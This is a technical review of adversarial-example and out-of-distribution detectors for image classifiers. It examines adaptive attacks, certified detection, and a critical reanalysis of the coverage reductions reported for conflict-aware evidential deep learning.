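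When an attacker runs PGD against the classifier alone, a detector may catch the resulting inputs only because the attacker didn't try to keep the detection score low. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries both to change the label and to lower the detection score. These aims can conflict, and an attacker who puts too much weight on evading the detector may fail to change the label.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten published detectors and defeated all of them with new attacks designed for the purpose. Some of the detectors were extra networks trained to recognise altered images, and others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or the inner layers. One used Monte Carlo dropout and flagged images on which the outputs varied a lot. It was the hardest to beat because its randomness forced the attacker to make larger changes,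 but it still failed because an attacker can average over many dropout patterns, just as the detector does. Some detectors that worked on handwritten digits did badly on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker was unaware of them.

### Why robust detection is hard

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks, although detection looks easier because the detector only has to refuse. A classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around an image $x$ with label $y$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it $y$, and if it either refuses or labels as $y$ each image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

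One can use this system to build a classifier that never rejects an input. Given an input $z$, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the original system accepts, and returns that image's label. If an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $z$, the search finds an accepted image, because $x$ is within range. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be $y$. A detector that is robust to changes of 8/255 therefore implies a classifier that is equally robust to changes of 4/255.

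Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of an input and refuses the input if the classifier labels any of them differently. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and changes its label, the classifier still correctly labels the image halfway between $x$ and the altered image. That halfway image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one, so the detector finds it and refuses the altered image.

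The theorem's classifier would take too much computation to use, because trying only three values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would mean checking $3^{3072}$ images. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that fast detectors are easier to build than fast robust classifiers. Tramèr uses it to check published claims. For 11 of the 13 detectors he examined, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known one. The results could still be correct, but it is more likely that the detectors were tested with weak attacks than that they reflect an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

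### Dirichlet networks under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether networks that output a Dirichlet distribution can detect attacks. They used Sensoy and colleagues' EDL, a Prior Network, a Posterior Network and a network distilled from an ensemble. Their main score was differential entropy, and they measured perturbation budgets in the $\ell_2$ norm.

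The first tests used label attacks, which run PGD on the classifier and ignore the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, EDL's AUPR for telling altered images from originals was between 42% and 48% at every budget, where guessing would give 50%. The Posterior Network reached 67% at a budget of 0.2 but fell to 31% at 4.0. With equal numbers of originals and altered images, a completely reversed ranking gives an AUPR of $1 - \ln 2$, or about 31%, so at the largest budget nearly every altered image looked less suspect than the originals. The attacks were not designed to cause this, but pushing an image deep into a wrong class also produced strong evidence for that class.

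The next tests used uncertainty attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to change the model's uncertainty, regardless of the predicted label. The table gives AUPR for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers that the attacker altered to look familiar to the model.

| Network | Unaltered | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 80.3% | 58.2% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
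| Posterior Network | 81.8% | 60.5% | 23.3% | 18.1% |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8% | 72.0% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Prior Network | 54.4% | 40.7% | 19.5% | 15.4% |

The test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which are the familiar ones, and 26,032 images of house numbers. If the familiar images are the positive class, random guessing gives an AUPR of 28% and a completely reversed ranking gives 15.4%, which matches the lowest value in the table. Altering the familiar images to look unfamiliar worked about as well.

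Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made the predicted labels more robust but didn't help any of the networks detect label attacks.

Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomized smoothing to avoid depending on particular attacks. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the majority decision across them, here whether to accept the image. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the same decision and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can reverse the majority decision. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 99% agreement, this limit is 0.23.

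With noise of 0.1, EDL correctly accepted 53% of CIFAR-10 images with a guarantee and correctly refused 55% of house numbers. With noise of 0.5, the shares were 13% and 94%. The Prior Network shifted in the opposite direction, to 100% and 0%, the same result as a detector that accepts everything. A decision guaranteed to be stable can still be wrong, and with noise of 0.1, EDL made guaranteed but wrong decisions for 43% of images. Training EDL on noisy images raised its two correct shares to 59% and 93%, but Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that it is hard to achieve high robustness on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

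### A recent detector with and without adaptation

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an ordinary trained classifier: a version of the energy score, an estimate of how easily a small change to the features would alter the decision, and a measure of how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Gursoy and Mansard tested the combination on four ImageNet classifiers with ten attacks that targeted only the classifier, mostly with a budget of 4/255.

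TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on all four classifiers, between 62% and 72%. It led the next best detector by 0.5 to 1.7 points. When the threshold flagged 5% of ordinary images, TriScore flagged only 6% to 13% of attacked ones, so at that threshold it was not much better than guessing. To catch 95% of attacked images, it would have had to flag 71% to 89% of ordinary ones.

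Gursoy and Mansard then ran an adaptive attack on 2,000 images per classifier, with full knowledge of the detector. The last two columns show the share of images that the classifier misclassified and the detector accepted, with a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images.

| Classifier | Misclassified before any attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Adaptive attack at its best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
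| ResNet-50 | 24% | 77% | 96% |
| RegNet | 15% | 45% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 20% | 33% | 87% |
| Swin-T | 19% | 16% | 99% |

The 33% for ViT-B/16 is a flattering starting point, since the same attack succeeded on 77% of images with ResNet-50. The Swin-T result is also hard to reconcile with the main test. Its undetected error rate of 16% is about what the classifier would produce without an attack, so either the attack changed few labels or TriScore flagged most of the images whose labels changed. But TriScore flagged only 7% of attacked Swin-T images in the main test. The adaptive results are much easier to interpret, because at the best settings the attack changed at least 99.7% of the previously correct labels.

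The images made to fool TriScore also evaded detection by energy, maximum softmax probability and three other scores at least 99% of the time, although nobody had optimised them against those scores. The failure therefore isn't specific to TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claim to attackers who don't.

### Adversarial training of the detector

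*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar images as its detector, and includes attacked images in the training. An image generator makes the training examples for the extra class by turning familiar images into related but different ones. The test attack uses PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts to raise the detection score of familiar images and lower that of unfamiliar ones.

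The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the one-class test, one CIFAR-10 class is familiar and the other nine are not, and the result is an average over the ten choices of familiar class.

| Test | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class against the other nine | Standard | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| One class against the other nine | Adversarial | 87.4% | 70.2% |
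| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Standard | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 75.6% | 37.8% |

An AUROC of 0.0% means that the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Adversarial training prevented this in the one-class test but lowered AUROC on unattacked images by about six points. On the near-OOD pair, AUROC under attack was still below chance.

The size of the reported gain again depends on the comparison. Mirzaei and colleagues report improving on existing methods by up to 50%. In the one-class tests, their detector beats the best earlier one by up to 49 points of AUROC. When all of CIFAR-10 is in-distribution and results are averaged over several OOD datasets, it beats ATD, an earlier adversarially trained detector, by 0.4 points.

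The choice of stand-ins also matters more under attack. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means 0 and 4, both with standard deviation 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the stand-ins also have mean 4, training puts the threshold at 2, and the attacked detector misses 7% of unfamiliar inputs. If the stand-ins have mean 6, the threshold moves to 3 and the detector misses 31%. Experiments with different stand-ins fit this pattern. On head scans, AUROC under attack was 1.3% after adversarial training with ImageNet photographs and 68.6% after training with the generated images. On CIFAR-10, where ImageNet photographs are similar to the test images, the generated images added less than a point.

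### A guarantee that the detector catches every attack

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector certified at budget $\epsilon$ if it flags every altered image within that budget whose label has changed. The guarantee covers attacks not yet invented, but it doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that flags every image would satisfy it.

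Their method relies on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast its outputs can change. Moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the outputs by at most $Ld$. Let $q$ be the margin, the gap between an image's largest and second-largest outputs. For a successful attack within an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$,

$$q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon - q(x)$$

The attacker must use part of the budget to overcome the original image's margin $q(x)$, and only the rest can build a margin for the wrong label. Since $q(x)$ is never negative, a detector that flags every image with a margin of $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ or less will catch every successful attack. If $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cutoff is about 0.14.

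Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR-10 images with SortNet, a network designed so that $L = 1$. The rule caught every attack, as the theorem requires, but it also flagged 10.5% of ordinary images at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. An older rule flags any image whose certified radius, within which no change can alter the label, is smaller than $\epsilon$. It had twice as many false alarms at a budget of 0.1. The paper's formula for that radius is $q/(\sqrt{2}L)$, which makes the two rules essentially identical, so the improvement must come from the constants or the implementation rather than the new theorem.

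For ordinary networks, no useful value of $L$ is available, so the defender estimates one near each input. The defender runs a short attack on the incoming image $z$, within the same budget, to produce $z'$. With margins measured for the label of $z$, the simpler of their two detectors flags the image if

$$q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\epsilon, \qquad L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}$$

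Substituting $L'$ into the inequality leaves $q(z') \le 0$, so the detector flags an image exactly when the defender's own attack can change its label or bring it to a tie. The test is reasonable because a successful adversarial example has a correctly labelled image nearby, but many ordinary images are also close to a different label. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught all the attacks in the test, with false-alarm rates of 29.5% at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Adversarial training makes labels harder to change, and at the larger budget it cut the second detector's false alarms from 93.6% to 32.2%.

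The guarantee now covers only some attacks. At a budget of 0.1, the simpler detector caught and certified 76% of the attacks. Certification requires $L'$ to be large enough for the particular pair of original and altered images. Only the tester has the original, so an operator can't tell which decisions are certified. An adaptive attack designed to produce wrong labels with large margins never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on at most 2.8% of ImageNet images. It did not directly target the defender's estimate of $L'$, so a better attack may exist.

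The budgets are also small. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 allows each pixel value to change by an average of about two-thirds of a brightness step. With a ResNet-50, the detectors already flagged more than half of ordinary images at that budget. The main budget in the TriScore test allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.

### A guarantee for batches

*USAD* controls false alarms instead, and only for whole batches. It measures how much the features of a batch of incoming images differ from those of a clean reference set. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and recalculates the difference for each random split. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the value that 95% of these differences fall below. A clean batch from the same source as the reference set then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm.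 This guarantee assumes that clean inputs are interchangeable with the reference images. Conformal prediction, a method of attaching error guarantees to predictions, relies on the same assumption.

The guarantee does not cover missed attacks, and an alarm doesn't identify which images are altered. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also trigger an alarm. If a system processes 10,000 clean images in batches of ten, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 alarms, each affecting ten images.

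Detection gets harder as batches shrink. An earlier test, which mainly compares average features, caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. *USAD* also compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to random noise. It caught nearly all attacked batches of ten at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Some of its test batches had only 20% of their images altered, but a single altered image among thousands of ordinary ones would be harder to detect.

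### Whether a shared benchmark exists

OpenOOD provides a common interface for generating attacked images, and Gursoy and Mansard used an extended version of it for their ten attacks. A common interface makes results on non-adaptive attacks easier to compare, but a fixed collection of altered images can't test a detector against adaptive attacks, which have to be designed for each detector. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. To use AutoAttack on detectors, Mirzaei and colleagues had to leave out the parts that assume a network with at least three outputs, because a detector outputs only a score.

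None of the detectors described here has a result on a shared adaptive benchmark comparable to OpenOOD. Their tests use different norms, budgets, attacker aims and metrics, and Barker and colleagues also measure coverage of attacked inputs for their conflict-aware EDL. Different test rules can change a single detector's results. Mirzaei and colleagues report figures for some rival detectors that differ from those in the original papers, because they used a larger budget and attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images. A common benchmark could fix the images, budgets and false-alarm rate, but people would still need to keep designing new attacks.

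### Signs of a weak attack

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the tester gave up too early. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several warning signs, mostly cases where the gradient has misled the attacker:

- The attack doesn't become more successful as the budget grows, or still fails when the budget is unlimited.
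- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker who can only query the network does better than one who can see inside it.
- Random changes fool the network where a gradient-based attack finds nothing.

In Kopetzki and colleagues' tests of a Posterior Network on sensor readings, an attack became less effective when its budget was increased. When the attacker altered unfamiliar readings to look familiar, AUPR fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at a budget of 0.5, then rose to 99.4% at 4.0. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the network was at least as vulnerable at 4.0 as at 0.5, but the attack did not find changes that were as effective.

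In RODEO's one-class CIFAR-10 test, an attacker who could only query the detector lowered its AUROC from 87.4% to 85.6%, while PGD lowered it to 70.2% and AutoAttack to 69.3%. The query-only attack was the weakest of the three, so the query sign is absent. PGD and AutoAttack are both strong attacks, and their similar results make the 70.2% more credible, though a better attack could still lower it.

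An adaptive attack can also be weak because of its settings. When Gursoy and Mansard put too much weight on evading TriScore, the attack succeeded on 25% of ViT-B/16 images, compared with 33% for the attack that ignored the detector. At the best weight they tried, it succeeded on 87%. If they had reported only the first setting, TriScore would have appeared to resist an attacker with full knowledge of it.

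## A reported 55% and 90% reduction, examined

Barker et al. reported in their 2026 conference paper that conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL), a post-hoc method, cut coverage by up to about 55% on OOD data and 90% on adversarial data. The closest match in the 2025 preprint is the test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. C-EDL accepted 4.69% of the house numbers, compared with 10.91% for plain EDL, a 57% reduction. It accepted 1.25% of attacked images, compared with 20.00% for plain EDL, a 94% reduction. But C-EDL also accepted fewer ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 54.70% compared with 67.34%.

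### Five copies and a measure of conflict

C-EDL makes five altered copies of each image, using rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels and a little random noise. These changes should not alter what the image shows. The same network processes each copy $t$ and returns a list of Dirichlet parameters $\alpha^{(t)}$. If the evidence varies widely between copies, the network's answer is fragile.

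Barker and colleagues measure two kinds of conflict. The first is variation between copies. For each class, they divide the standard deviation of its five parameters, $\sigma_k$, by their mean, $\mu_k$, and average over the classes:

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

The second is competition between classes within one copy. For each pair of classes, let $m$ be the smaller parameter, $M$ the larger, and $S$ the total for that copy. Then

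$$C_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\left(1-\exp\left[-1.5\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left(\frac{2m^2}{M S}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

With the settings in the main experiments, their formula for the total conflict simplifies to

$$C = 1 - \tfrac12\left[(1-C_{\text{intra}})^2 + (1-C_{\text{inter}})^2\right]$$

C-EDL averages the five lists of parameters and multiplies the result by $e^{-C}$. This leaves the predicted class unchanged and lowers the total, so the uncertainty rises. Since $C$ can't exceed 1, the scaling removes at most 63% of the total.

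Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses finds strong evidence for a cat in three copies and equally strong evidence for a dog in the other two. Then $C$ is 0.44, and the two steps have these effects:

| Stage | Parameters for cat, dog, horse | Vacuity | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 28, 1, 1 or 1, 28, 1 | 0.10 | −4.80 |
| Average of the five copies | 17.2, 11.8, 1 | 0.10 | −3.43 |
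| After scaling for conflict | 11.1, 7.6, 0.6 | 0.15 | −3.29 |

Every copy has the same total, so only the scaling changes the vacuity. The main experiments measure uncertainty with differential entropy. Averaging the copies already raises it a lot, and the conflict term adds little.

The formulas have two minor flaws. Barker and colleagues prove that more conflict never lowers $C$, but the proof assumes that a standard deviation can't exceed its mean. With five positive numbers it can reach almost twice the mean, and for the dog class above the ratio is 1.12. If the average ratio over classes passed 1, further variation would lower $C$. This should be rare with ten or more classes, since most of them get little evidence from any copy. The scaling also shrinks the 1 that EDL adds to each class's evidence. With three classes and no evidence in any copy, the vacuity would therefore be 1.63,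 which is too large to be the share of belief given to "I do not know". The scores may still rank images well.

### The test and its thresholds

The networks are small, with two convolutional layers and two hidden dense layers each, much like LeNet, a design from the 1990s. Barker and colleagues trained them from scratch and averaged ten runs for each of six pairs of datasets. Three pairs use MNIST digits as the ID data, with Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (Japanese characters) or EMNIST (letters and digits) as the OOD data. Two use CIFAR-10 as the ID data, with SVHN or CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The last uses Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, as the ID data and photographs of Australian weeds as the OOD data.

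EMNIST is an odd choice as the out-of-distribution set, because ten of its 47 classes are digits that an MNIST classifier ought to recognise. If the classes are equally common, about 21% of the images are digits, and accepting them counts as an error. Plain EDL accepts only 10.7% of EMNIST, so it must reject at least half of the digits, and C-EDL scores better by rejecting more.

Each method gets its own threshold for each pair of datasets, chosen by Youden's rule on validation images from both. The OOD validation images come from the same dataset as the OOD test images, so the experiments don't show what coverage the same threshold would give on OOD images from other datasets.

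C-EDL loses two to three percentage points of ID coverage on the MNIST pairs and 10 to 16 points on the other pairs. Barker and colleagues describe this loss as marginal, which is fair only for the MNIST pairs.

Reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SVHN rises despite this loss, from 95.9% for EDL to 98.0% for C-EDL. These figures almost certainly cover only accepted images, because a LeNet-like network would not label 96% of all CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the accuracy generally rises as a method refuses more of them. If so, EDL accepts and correctly labels 65% of all CIFAR-10 test images, and C-EDL 54%. C-EDL also accepts and mislabels fewer images, 1.1% of the test set compared with 2.8% for EDL.

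### The same results at equal ID coverage

The Gaussian conversion gives a rough idea of how C-EDL would do if it accepted as many ID images as EDL. If ID and OOD scores have equal spread, their separation in standard deviations is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(C_{\text{ID}}) - \Phi^{-1}(C_{\text{OOD}})$$

For C-EDL on CIFAR-10 with SVHN, this is 0.118 + 1.676, or 1.79. EDL's ID coverage of 67.34% corresponds to a threshold of 0.449 on the same scale. At that threshold, C-EDL would accept $\Phi(0.449 - 1.79)$, or about 8.9%, of the SVHN images. OOD coverage then falls by 18% instead of 57%.

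The table shows this calculation for all six pairs. The columns headed "at EDL's ID coverage" are the resulting estimates, and the others are Barker and colleagues' results. All figures are percentages, with EDL's result before the arrow and C-EDL's after it.

| ID and OOD data | ID coverage | OOD coverage | C-EDL's OOD coverage at EDL's ID coverage | Adversarial coverage | C-EDL's adversarial coverage at EDL's ID coverage |
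|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 96.6 → 94.2 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 3.6 | 52.2 → 15.5 | 22.4 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 95.4 → 92.4 | 3.2 → 1.9 | 3.4 | 20.9 → 3.0 | 5.2 |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 92.7 → 89.9 | 10.7 → 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.8 → 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.3 → 54.7 | 10.9 → 4.7 | 8.9 | 20.0 → 1.3 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.3 → 53.2 | 17.2 → 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.0 → 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Oxford Flowers, weeds | 63.7 → 47.5 | 8.9 → 1.8 | 4.6 | 13.6 → 1.9 | 4.9 |

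The OOD gain disappears on the MNIST pairs and shrinks to between 14% and 18% on the CIFAR-10 pairs. Oxford Flowers is the only dataset where C-EDL still accepts about half as many OOD images as EDL. The adversarial gains shrink much less. The reduction is still 86% on CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and the smallest on any pair is 57%.

Judging by the spread over the ten runs, C-EDL's remaining OOD lead on SVHN is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but small. The conversion gives an AUROC of 88.3% for EDL and 89.8% for C-EDL. An operator who wanted to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images would see little difference, since EDL would also accept about 49% of SVHN images and C-EDL about 44%. However, this estimate applies the Gaussian assumption far beyond the measured thresholds.

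The MNIST estimates need more caution, because the conference slides by Barker et al. report AUROCs for Fashion-MNIST that point the other way. They give 98.42% for EDL and 99.84% for C-EDL, which would be a clear gain on OOD images. However, C-EDL's AUROC is hard to reconcile with its coverage. For any set of scores, the largest gap $J$ between ID and OOD coverage satisfies

$$J \ge 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUROC})}$$

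An AUROC of 99.84% therefore means that some threshold gives a gap of at least 94.3 points. Barker and colleagues chose C-EDL's threshold to maximise this gap on validation images, but the gap on the test images is only 92.2 points. A poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the two-point shortfall, because there were thousands of validation images. The AUROC and the coverage may come from different runs or different scores, and the OOD gain on this pair remains uncertain until somebody reconciles them.

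The slides also show how much the choice of metric matters for attacked images. C-EDL accepts 15.5% of them and EDL accepts 52.2%, but their AUROCs are 98.3% and 96.6%. By the same inequality, EDL has some threshold at which its ID coverage exceeds its adversarial coverage by at least 74 points, compared with 44 points at the threshold used in the test. Much of EDL's apparent weakness on this pair may therefore come from the choice of threshold, which Youden's rule set using unaltered images of clothes and no attacked ones.

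### Averaging the copies does most of the work

To isolate the conflict term, Barker and colleagues tested a version that averages the five copies and stops there. They also included smoothed EDL, which adds random noise to 50 copies of the image and takes the median of their uncertainties, and relaxed EDL, the version by Chen and colleagues that shrinks the amount added to each class's evidence. The results for CIFAR-10 with SVHN, again in per cent and with the Gaussian estimates in the last two columns, are:

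| Method | ID coverage | OOD coverage | Adversarial coverage | OOD coverage at 67.3% ID coverage | Adversarial coverage at 67.3% ID coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 67.3 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| Relaxed EDL | 62.6 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 17.7 |
| Smoothed EDL | 65.6 | 10.4 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Copies averaged, no conflict term | 60.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| C-EDL | 54.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

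At equal ID coverage, averaging alone achieves about 95% of the reduction on attacked images and more than 80% on OOD images. Barker and colleagues cite the raw drop from 6.6% to 4.7% as evidence that the conflict term is highly important, but ID coverage also falls by six points at the same step.

On MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, the conflict term makes almost no difference under any of three uncertainty measures. Adversarial coverage is 16.4% with averaging and 15.5% with C-EDL under differential entropy, 14.7% and 14.3% under total evidence, and 17.7% and 17.6% under mutual information. Varying the scaling strength between a quarter of its usual value and twice its usual value also has no consistent effect. Adversarial coverage ranges from 10.5% to 17.2%, and the weakest setting does better than the usual one.

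The type of copy matters far more. On the same pair, averaging only rotated copies lowered adversarial coverage to 6.3% at an ID coverage of 94.8%. The full method, with all three kinds of alteration and the conflict term, accepted more than twice as many attacked images, even though its ID coverage was slightly lower. Adding the conflict term to the rotated copies lowered adversarial coverage further, to 4.1%, while noise alone at the usual strength left adversarial coverage above 40%. Rotation probably helps because the attack computes its changes for an upright image, so turning the image moves them away from the positions where they work.

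The conflict term does help in two cases. On MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, adding it to a version that uses Monte Carlo dropout instead of altered copies cut OOD coverage from 7.6% to 1.8% and adversarial coverage from 38.8% to 21.6%, while lowering ID coverage by about one point. On Oxford Flowers, averaging lowered OOD coverage from 8.9% to 5.6%, and the conflict term lowered it further, to 1.8%. Nearly all of the OOD gain on that pair comes from the conflict term, because at EDL's ID coverage, averaging alone would give an OOD coverage of about 10%, no better than EDL, while C-EDL would give 4.6%.

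More copies also help, but they slow the system down. With ten copies, adversarial coverage on Fashion-MNIST fell from 15.5% to 8.2%. With 50, it fell to 4.3%, while ID coverage dropped to 90.8%. Processing the test data took 1.15 seconds with EDL, 5.12 seconds with five copies and 48 seconds with 50. Even five copies took more than four times as long as EDL, though Barker and colleagues call the added time negligible.

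### Smoothed and relaxed EDL

Comparing C-EDL only with plain EDL overstates its benefit, because smoothed EDL already achieves most of the reduction on CIFAR-10. Smoothed EDL accepts 3.3% of the attacked house-number images, compared with 20.0% for plain EDL. At equal ID coverage, C-EDL accepts about 2.8% and smoothed EDL about 3.7%, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

On MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, smoothed EDL accepts 48.8% of the attacked images. The size of its noise may explain the difference. Barker and colleagues used the same standard deviation, 0.01, for every dataset. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.55, well above the attack's budget of 0.1. On an MNIST image, which has fewer pixels, the norm is 0.28, well below the attack's budget of 1.0. The ablation suggests stronger noise would help. When Barker and colleagues averaged noisy copies and raised the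 noise from 0.005 to 0.02, adversarial coverage fell from 49.9% to 31.6% with no loss of ID coverage. Smoothed EDL could therefore be much more competitive on MNIST if its noise were tuned for that dataset.

On Oxford Flowers, relaxed EDL accepts far more of the flowers than C-EDL (64.8% compared with 47.5%) and fewer attacked images (1.25% compared with 1.93%), but slightly more OOD images (2.3% compared with 1.8%). If C-EDL accepted as many flowers as relaxed EDL, it would accept an estimated 4.9% of OOD images and 5.2% of attacked ones, so relaxed EDL would be ahead on both. Relaxed EDL should have its largest advantage on this dataset pair, because Oxford Flowers has by far the most classes. Relaxed EDL needs its own training, while C-EDL works on an already trained network, so a user could also try applying C-EDL to a relaxed network, though none of the comparisons includes that combination.

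### What the attacks changed

The attacked images in these tests are almost certainly the OOD ones. An MNIST digit attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 would look nearly the same as the original, and EDL would accept most such digits, as it does ordinary ones. But EDL accepted only 1.2% of the attacked images at that budget. The 90% claim is therefore about altered images of clothes and house numbers that get accepted as familiar, not the usual kind of adversarial example, such as a 3 altered so that the classifier reads it as an 8.

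The main attack is projected gradient descent, which needs a correct label. A coat has no correct digit, so the attack must use a stand-in label, and pushing the image away from that label may not increase the total evidence and can even reduce it. This would explain why adversarial coverage is sometimes lower than coverage of the unaltered OOD images. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, C-EDL accepts 4.7% of the unaltered house numbers and 1.3% after the attack. On the EMNIST and CIFAR-100 pairs, the attack lowered coverage even for plain EDL, so these results show little about resistance to an attacker.

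An attacker who wants an image of a house number accepted could submit it unaltered. C-EDL's coverage against such an attacker is therefore at least 4.7%, its coverage of unaltered OOD images, so the reduction from EDL's 20.0% is at most 77%, not 94%. If the two methods had equal ID coverage, C-EDL's OOD coverage would be an estimated 8.9%, and the reduction would be at most 55%.

The strongest evidence comes from Fashion-MNIST, where the attack clearly worked against EDL, raising its coverage from 2.5% to 52.2%. C-EDL's coverage rose only to 15.5%, and its advantage appears with all three uncertainty measures and remains after adjusting for ID coverage. C-EDL therefore improves on plain EDL against an attacker who doesn't know about the copies, though most of the improvement comes from the averaging.

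Barker and colleagues also used a single-step gradient attack and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Neither was very effective. Under the single-step attack, EDL never accepted more than 4.4% of the images. As the salt-and-pepper noise got stronger, the share EDL accepted fell from 1.7% to 0.2%, presumably because a noisier picture of a coat looks even less like a digit.

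None of the three attacks is designed to keep the conflict low or make the copies agree. An adaptive attacker could compute the gradient through the rotations, shifts and scaling, and average it over many random copies, much as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat a detector based on dropout. A simpler test is to attack the uncertainty score directly, as Kopetzki and colleagues did with plain EDL.

An online summary of the conference paper by Barker et al. lists the same three kinds of attack and no adaptive attacks. The experiment code is public, in team-daniel's *Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning*, so other researchers could add both tests.

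## Whether detection keeps decisions reliable when data shift

Operators install detectors mainly to prevent wrong decisions, but refusing an unfamiliar input does this only if the classifier would have misclassified it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. A detector that refused every image at the first step would discard four correct labels for each error it prevented. At the third step, most of its refusals would prevent errors. The definition of covariate shift doesn't determine at which step a detector should start refusing.

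Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. In the median test with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted the ID images that the classifier mislabeled.

A perfect detector of out-of-distribution images still misses the classifier's errors on in-distribution (ID) images, and the share of all errors it misses depends on how common unfamiliar images are. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 ID images, and it gets every image of a new class wrong. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, the detector misses 6% of all errors. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs show new classes, it misses 624 of 724 errors, or 86%.

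The ranking of real detectors also depends on whether the goal is to catch the classifier's errors or to catch OOD images. Guérin and colleagues ran six detectors on 54 combinations of network and shifted data. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. It accepts an input only if the input's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. Leaving mislabelled training images out when drawing the boxes raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little effect on precision.

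### Shifted images of known classes

The full-spectrum test that Zhang and colleagues included in OpenOOD v1.5 adds shifted images of known classes to the ID side. For ImageNet-1K, these are photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, renditions such as drawings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs (ImageNet-V2). The OOD images stay the same. A detector therefore has to accept a drawing of a dog while still rejecting a photograph of an unknown animal.

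Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. The table includes GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

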